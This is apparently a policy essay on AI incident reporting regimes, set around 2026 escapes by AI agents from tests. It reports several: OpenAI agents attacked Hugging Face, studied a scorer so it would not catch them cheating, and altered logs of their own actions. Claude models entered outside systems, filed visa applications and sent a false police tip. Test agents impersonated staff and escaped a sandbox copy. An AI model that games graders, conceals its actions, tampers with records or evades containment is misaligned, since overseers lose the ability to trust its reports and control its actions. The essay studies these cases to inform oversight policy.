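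A 91-page analysis, published on August 26 alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would not catch them cheating, and they had also tampered with records of their own actions. A company that believed the first explanation might only hide its answer keys better, and would miss that its models were concealing what they had done.

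So even a short outside investigation found an error in the company's first account, but OpenAI limited what the investigation covered. The investigators looked only at events up to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

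The NTSB asked the same questions about the FAA after the Washington collision, and most of its criticism came from the answers. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and isolated its tests more strictly. That may well be true, but it can't be confirmed from the METR and Redwood report. METR wants more than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

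### Did anyone have to report it?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The official was plainly right on most of the law's four definitions, since nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception is less clear, because the agents hid what they were doing and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But the official spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of tampering, and meeting that definition would still require showing that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no escape by AI agents had yet clearly met the standard.

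A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That would be a good reason to exclude an attack on OpenAI by criminals, but in this case the company's own models did the hacking, and a law on frontier AI safety has strong reason to cover that. The chair of the committee that held the hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter bill in 2024, now says the current law should be stronger.

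OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that it met the definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

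The EU's rules have nevertheless achieved more here than California's. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had published voluntarily insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules, and says it is unclear whether they cover models that escape while a company is still testing them. Nobody has yet published the companies' answers.

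OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in other cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it filed nothing about two earlier episodes. In one, its agents used a German website as a message board. In the other, outside researchers say the agents looked for flaws to exploit in RubyGems, an online library of software. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation. (Hennis writes that OpenAI did file a report about the German website, but Euractiv had its information from the Commission, and Fischer and Presta also say the filing concerned Hugging Face.)

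### Who tells the public

Several more incidents came to light in the months after the breach. The table shows how people learned about each of them:

| Incident | Who revealed it | What prompted this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Reuters | Journalists' own reporting |
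| OpenAI agents target RubyGems | Independent security researchers | The researchers' own investigation |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | The Wall Street Journal and Google | The newspaper asked Google for comment, nearly two months later |
| Anthropic's Claude enters outside companies' systems | Anthropic | Disclosures began nine days after OpenAI's admission |
| Claude files visa applications and a false police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic found them among its models' unintended actions |
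| Test agents probe Epoch AI's website | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Both organisations chose to publish |

No mandatory report appears in the middle column. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, likewise notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has revealed, so it can't show what share of incidents companies disclose voluntarily.

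Even when companies disclose incidents, they often do so late. After an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### Anthropic's accounts of its own models

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has been the most forthcoming of the large developers. Between July 30 and September 9 it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. It also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence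 that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

OpenAI's admission probably contributed to Anthropic's first disclosure. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore as much evidence of how one company's scandal affects its rivals as of Anthropic's own habits. Something similar happened at American workplaces when a regulator publicised a neighbour's violations.

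In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but found the real form on a department website when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

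Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew what had happened. Deadlines like New York's 72 hours start when a company learns of an incident, so Anthropic could have taken two months to notice the tip and still reported it on time. To close this gap, which also exists for carmakers that collect no crash data, the law would need to require companies to look for incidents. GovAI suggests specifying what records developers must keep, which would be a step in that direction.

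### Washington starts to ask

The visa disclosure had an unusually quick effect. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents.

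The guidance is broader than any of the laws. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and companies can share both with the agencies. Under the guidance, companies should also preserve evidence, find root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

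Under this definition, the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both seem to qualify. But companies don't have to follow the guidance, and no statute backs the White House's "must". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that other laws apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a breach exposes personal data or matters to a listed company's investors.

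The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, would leave the main gap open. It would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths or a loss of control, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, even though that breach began in a structured test.

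A company deciding whether to report an incident voluntarily also has to consider who will read the report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The EU sent its information requests to two companies that had already published a lot. This was reasonable if the documents were inadequate, but a competitor that had kept quiet might conclude that silence was safer. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would limit the penalties for companies that report early and candidly.

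### Two small organisations publish their mistakes

In October, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute. They tried to find hidden parts of the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they detected that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one.

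Trajectory and Epoch both published reports on November 13. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator had asked for them. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three standards for firms that test AI: get consent from anyone the test may affect, monitor the agents during the test, and report fully afterwards.

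Neely thinks each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, and it would also help explain OpenAI's admission, since Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack and called the police. Incidents are easiest to expose when a victim notices them, but if a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's computers, only the developer can report it.

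It is too soon to say whether the two reports have done more for testing standards than any AI bill, as Neely also claims. Epoch has proposed standards, but three weeks later it is unclear whether other testing firms will adopt them.

### How much stays hidden?

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about important risks and events in filings that researchers can check. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 21 listed companies to 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms linked to AI. They searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

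Four incidents (1.3%) appeared in the filings. In three more cases, the company mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without identifying the incident. For 278 of the incidents, the company wrote about AI risks in general, but what it wrote matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases.

The disclosed incidents tended to involve heavy losses or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from Cruise. More severe incidents were not noticeably more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosures, the study could easily have missed a difference.

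None of this shows that companies broke the law, because they have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an error that harms one customer of a trillion-dollar company may not qualify. The figures also depend heavily on Alphabet and Meta, which account for 167 of the 307 incidents. The study covers only listed companies, and it excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its filings will be worth checking in the same way.

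*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined the easier question of whether companies had ever warned investors about the general type of harm. AI models classified the incidents and filings, and people checked samples of the results. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the risk of a chatbot giving harmful replies, but not the kind of harm done when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

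Investors may learn little even about the incidents that count as covered, since almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record risks to the company more than harms to other people. That is to be expected from rules written for investors, and it is a reason not to rely on those rules for public accountability.

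Both studies start from public databases, which depend largely on the news. Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news articles automatically. A failure that a company fixed without making it public would not appear in these databases. The studies can therefore show how many publicly known incidents are missing from filings, but not how many incidents never became public.

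As with hospitals' incident counts, the databases' totals could rise just because more journalists were reporting incidents. Their definitions of an incident also differ, since some include potential harm and others require actual harm. The databases are still useful for finding examples, and a company can't decide what goes in them, as it can with its own reports.

Only developers' own records could provide a count that didn't depend on publicity. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Nobody knows what share of the total these are. Automatic monitoring would also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

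### Can staff speak up safely?

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

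The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that invites investigators in still needs rules about confidential information, and safety researchers can break them. But the effect on reporter trust depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they think a frank conversation with an outside evaluator could get them fired, they will be more guarded in the next investigation, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The drop in Dutch controllers' reports after a prosecution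 suggests that one well-known case can have this effect. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff before and after the dismissals, so there is no way to check whether the dismissals had it too.

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's law requires developers to maintain channels for whistleblowers and forbids retaliation against them, and staff whose rights are violated can sue and recover their legal fees. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks when they raise concerns with the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't among the listed recipients. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

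These laws protect people who report a serious danger or a violation, but they do much less for an engineer reporting their own mistake, such as accidentally connecting a test to the internet. That engineer needs the kind of protection American pilots and Danish air traffic controllers have, and no AI law offers it. A developer could promise it to its own staff, but they would have to trust their employer to keep the promise.

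Some employees are willing to speak in public. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for AI development to slow down, Mission Local reports. But signing a letter alongside many colleagues is safer than reporting a specific failure, so the letter is weak evidence of how many employees would report one.

### Do people trust AI companies more when they disclose?

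Governments hope their AI rules will build trust. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as "helping build public trust", and the European Commission expects its rules to give people greater confidence in AI.

Polls so far show no sign that AI's reporting rules and disclosures have built public trust. In an AP-NORC survey published on October 8, 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Europe and North America more nervous about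 AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited.

These results shouldn't be blamed on disclosure, and they don't show that the reporting laws have failed. Most people have probably never heard of the laws. The polls also measure attitudes to AI rather than views of its developers' honesty, and someone could admire the frankness of Anthropic's reports and be more frightened of AI after reading them. More worry may be warranted, since agents broke into several organisations over the summer.

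No published experiment appears to have tested whether safety disclosures or reporting rules change people's trust in AI companies. The nearest evidence, on doctors and government agencies, is mixed.

The Hugging Face case suggests an experiment in which researchers describe the same breach to several groups but vary whether the developer, the victim or a journalist revealed it first. If voluntary candour earns trust, people should trust the developer most when it made the disclosure itself. Researchers could also tell some participants that the law required the report, to test whether people give a developer less credit for honesty when it had no choice. Another group would read nothing about the breach, to represent the public when a developer stays silent.

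## Is AI enough like these sectors for their evidence to apply?

Whether evidence from another industry applies to AI depends on why a rule worked there and whether the same cause could operate at an AI company. Advocates of AI incident reporting often compare AI with aviation, and sceptics reply that a language model is nothing like an airliner, but neither point does much to answer that question.

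At one American railroad, close-call reporting probably prevented derailments because crews stopped hiding damaged switches. For that result to carry over, staff at an AI developer would have to know about dangers their managers don't, already be keeping quiet about them out of fear, believe a promise of protection, and work for managers who would fix the problem. The difference between writing software and driving trains doesn't matter, but the argument fails if any of these four conditions does. If each is 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

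Aviation's low accident rate has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence of what reporting does in aviation, and it can't be stronger evidence of what reporting would do for AI.

### Would protection make AI staff speak up?

AI engineers make mistakes that others could learn from, such as leaving a test connected to the internet, and they could lose their jobs over them. A promise of protection could therefore encourage them to report, much as it does pilots, if they believed it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries and doubt that aviation's voluntary schemes would suit AI. One reason is that unions help run the airlines' staff programmes but barely exist at AI companies. When Delta's pilots objected to how the airline was using their reports, they could leave the programme together,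 which gave them much more leverage than an engineer acting alone would have.

Fear may also explain less of the under-reporting in AI than in these sectors. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Flores describes how a cloud firewall caught an escape by ROME, an agent belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff took it for an ordinary security incident until they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own training records. The missing information was in logs that nobody had checked, so flight-data monitoring is a better model for such cases than NASA's reporting forms. Staff would still need to report things that logs don't record, such as a manager cutting a safety test short to meet a launch date.

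McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes companies' silence about incidents to fear of lawsuits. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies would contribute, but few have. Their fear is understandable, since in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits are pending. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That would help engineers, but it could leave injured people with less evidence.

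GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours for companies that report early. Flores thinks it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, but a safe harbour for a company is closer to the FAA's self-disclosure programme for airlines. The Southwest scandal is a good reason for regulators to check that developers carry out their repairs, as GovAI also recommends. The evidence from NASA's system and from Denmark concerns individuals who admit honest mistakes, so it supports protecting engineers rather than companies.

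### Could developers learn from one another?

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, a professor of aviation, compares AI companies with early aviation companies, which worked on safety separately and learned mostly from crashes. American airlines later joined regulators and unions in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and agreed not to compete on safety. Higgins proposes a similar body for AI, and a button in every AI product that would send a user's complaint to both that body and the company.

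The best argument that evidence from these sectors applies to AI is that different developers' systems share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, notes that a trick for getting past one language model's safeguards can work on many others. Yet Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people tend to report such flaws to only one company. Their tool is meant to send one report to everyone affected, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when it launched.

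Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and turn them into advice. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a precedent. The proposal's named drafters don't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose agents caused many of the incidents of 2026.

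Competition may discourage AI developers from sharing incident reports. An airline can warn others about a runway without helping its rivals compete, but an AI developer may have to reveal trade secrets about how it trained a model.

Members of an exchange would also have to agree on what to report. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident, and loose definitions make it easier to avoid reporting. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

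A reportable incident can be defined precisely when the use of AI is narrow. For financial markets, *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes reporting any AI-driven trade that moves a price by more than 5% or shifts trading volume more than 20% from its 30-day average. No such threshold could cover a model that writes software, gives medical advice and books flights. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a short list of tightly defined harms and adding to it as reports come in.

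Even with a shared definition, it is unclear what to divide the number of incidents by. Airlines can count flights, but AI tasks vary enormously in length. Suppose two developers have ten incidents each:

| Developer | Tasks | Average length | Total hours | Incidents per million tasks | Incidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 6 minutes | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10,000 | 20 hours | 200,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

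Counted by task, B's agents are 100 times as dangerous as A's. Counted by hour, they are half as dangerous.

The causes of AI incidents are also harder to share. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made a model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) report in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. A mechanic who finds a cracked bolt can tell every airline to inspect that bolt, but OpenAI had nothing so specific to pass on. Developers also replace their models within months, while an airliner may fly for decades, so a lesson about one model can soon be out of date. Lessons about internet connections, permissions and alarms should last longer, and several of the failures of 2026 involved problems of these kinds.

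### Pressure from rivals and the public

Nuclear companies pushed one another to improve because they believed that one accident could ruin them all. AI developers have some reason to think the same, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for everyone, and there are few enough leading companies to meet in one room. But American nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could let each other inspect their plants without losing customers. An AI developer that let a rival's inspectors in would show them its most valuable secrets. American developers also have no joint insurer that charges more for a poor rating, and no regulator with a power comparable to the NRC's power to close a badly run plant.

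The small number of developers also makes anonymity difficult. If only five companies run a certain kind of agent, a random guess has a 20% chance of identifying the source of an anonymised report, and an engineer at a rival company would probably guess correctly much more often. One freight railroad left its close-call reporting scheme because of a similar concern.

Publicity may work better than peer pressure. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers would enter a "race to the top" if they had to publish their safety measures and let outsiders verify them. In other industries, publicity worked best when workers, investors or residents could put pressure on managers. Skilled AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and many business customers can switch models, so AI companies should feel some of this pressure. The pressure will be weaker when the victims are third parties, as when a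 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, because customers may not care.

Publishing incident counts could also penalize companies that test thoroughly. Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so a developer could improve its record by testing less, just as a surgeon can improve theirs by turning away the sickest patients. Bommasani and colleagues suggest rewarding developers that test thoroughly before release by exempting them from some mandatory reports. But the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after they made this proposal, began in a test, so such an exemption could excuse companies from reporting some of the most important incidents.

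Cybersecurity may be the closest precedent, because its failures also involve software and hurt many strangers. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% when companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the rule deterred careless practices. Complaints are an imperfect measure, since many people never learn how a thief got their details, but this finding is better evidence about AI than any from restaurants or railways.

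### Who investigates, and with what evidence?

The case for applying other sectors' practices to AI is strongest for independent investigation, because it has already worked there once. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and corrected the company's account of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a permanent agency for such investigations in 2024. GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing or a company's internal use.

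AI investigators could have an advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat a real crash to test its causes. They could rerun an agent a thousand times with small changes to see what alters its behaviour, but only if the company has kept the model and its records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs of what agents did, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used.

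On the other hand, AI agents can hide or alter evidence of what they did, unlike flight recorders. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for thinking about cheating led them to conceal it, so an agent's written reasoning may mislead investigators. OpenAI's agents also tampered with records of their own actions. Developers therefore need logs that agents can't alter. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Hugging Face could not do this when it announced the attack.

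### Harm that nobody reports

An investigator also needs someone to question. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what it does. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used such models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. A criminal who released such a worm would not report it. Large cloud companies could watch for misuse of the models they host, but Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, warns that such controls are less effective when people run models themselves. Monitoring individual requests also threatens users' privacy more than monitoring training does.

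Pesticides may be a better precedent than aircraft for harm that is widely scattered. Wei and Heim describe a network in which farm workers, doctors, poison centres and laboratories supply information, because no single group sees every poisoning. The equivalent for AI might include banks, hospitals and security firms. Ordinary users would also need an easy way to report. In a European poll, 81% of people who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. This is a point in favour of Higgins's button.

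But people can report only what they notice. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it. Suppose, though, that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Over a billion conversations, 10,000 people would receive it, but each would see only one plausible answer. The company might have to search its own logs to find the pattern.

### Would reporting become a ritual?

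Some sceptics think aviation's practices suit only systems that engineers understand well. A pilot's checklist is useful because people know what has to be true before an aircraft can take off safely, and nobody has such a list for a new AI model. If a developer copied the procedures anyway, staff might find them pointless and get used to skipping steps because nothing bad had happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster, called this the normalisation of deviance. *Mind the Gap* (2024) makes a related argument about security flaws, calling attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a flaw.

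Defenders of reporting can reply that it is most useful when people don't yet know what to look for. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators who ask for reports of harm can discover risks without having to predict them. Some of the 2026 failures also had causes that any engineer would understand, such as a faulty set-up that connected a test to the internet.

Hospitals' experience, however, supports the sceptics. Hospital staff filed millions of reports, and many received only an automatic thank-you. The same could easily happen in AI if developers had to report every near miss. Wei and Heim cite a medical estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Heavy fines for failing to report a near miss could also lead developers to report everything, as some banks do. GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reports mandatory would therefore work best with a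 short list of events, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission.

### Would confidentiality shield companies?

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported his own flying mistake to NASA, worries that the proposed exchange would protect its members more than the public. Unlike NASA's system, the exchange would centre on the participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Gupta and colleagues describe a similar problem in finance, where banks report AI failures to regulators in confidence and the public rarely hears about them.

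Accascina proposes keeping the reports confidential but publishing the lessons. A company could correct errors or point out a specific danger in publishing, but it could not decide alone what to withhold. The draft plan for the exchange would partly do this. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits.

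Flores raises the harder problem that overseers of AI see mostly what companies choose to show them, whereas air traffic controllers can see aircraft on radar whether or not a pilot files a report. Accascina's reply, that a common record would be better than none, is true but does not dispute this. An exchange that relied on volunteers would have no equivalent of Washington's radar records to check its reports against.

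### One near miss under two designs

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that orders drugs for hospitals, using a practice copy of a supplier's website. An engineer has mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. When the copy fails to load, the agent finds the real site and tries to order 4,000 vials of insulin, much as the agent in Hoefer's account filed real visa applications. The supplier's software rejects the order because the account number is invented. The engineer discovers this in the logs the next morning, and nobody else has noticed.

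In a confidential reporting system, she can report to an outside body that cannot punish her. An analyst calls her, finds similar reports from two other companies, and warns every developer to disconnect such tests from the internet. In a public system, the company must report to a regulator within 72 hours, and the regulator publishes the report under the company's name.

| Who | What they learn under the confidential design | What they learn under the public design |
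|---|---|---|
| Her managers | The general warning, unless she also tells them | The whole story, since they have to write the report |
| Other developers | The cause and the remedy | The company's name and whatever its lawyers approve |
| The supplier | That some developer's agent reached its site, if the outside body tells it | Which developer was responsible |
| The regulator | The general warning | This company's near miss and any earlier ones |
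| The public | The general warning | The published report |

A confidential reporting system fails if the person reporting doesn't trust the promise of confidentiality, or if her employer forbids her to share logs and the analyst can't work out what the AI agent was doing. Other developers may ignore the warnings it produces. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't tell a reckless company with 20 near misses from a careful company with one.

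The public design gives her a reason to close the connection and say nothing. Her managers might argue that a rejected order isn't an incident, or stop checking logs so that the 72 hours never begin. If they do report it, newspapers may shame the company for a near miss that a less careful rival would never have found.

Suppose ten developers each have a near miss like this. If 60% of engineers would report it in confidence to an outside body, but only 10% would tell managers who had to make it public, the outside body can expect six reports and the regulator one. Six reports would reveal a pattern, but only the regulator could hold anyone accountable. Under either design, a rule requiring companies to keep and search their logs could uncover all ten near misses.

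Wei and Heim think that learning and accountability usually need separate systems, and a developer could have both. The engineer would report in confidence while her company reported to the regulator. Governments would have to avoid the duplicate duties that have built up in cybersecurity, where 22 American federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements. They would also need a rule for when both reports describe the same event. The FAA's limits on using pilots' reports to NASA could be a model, since similar limits would protect the engineer without protecting her company.
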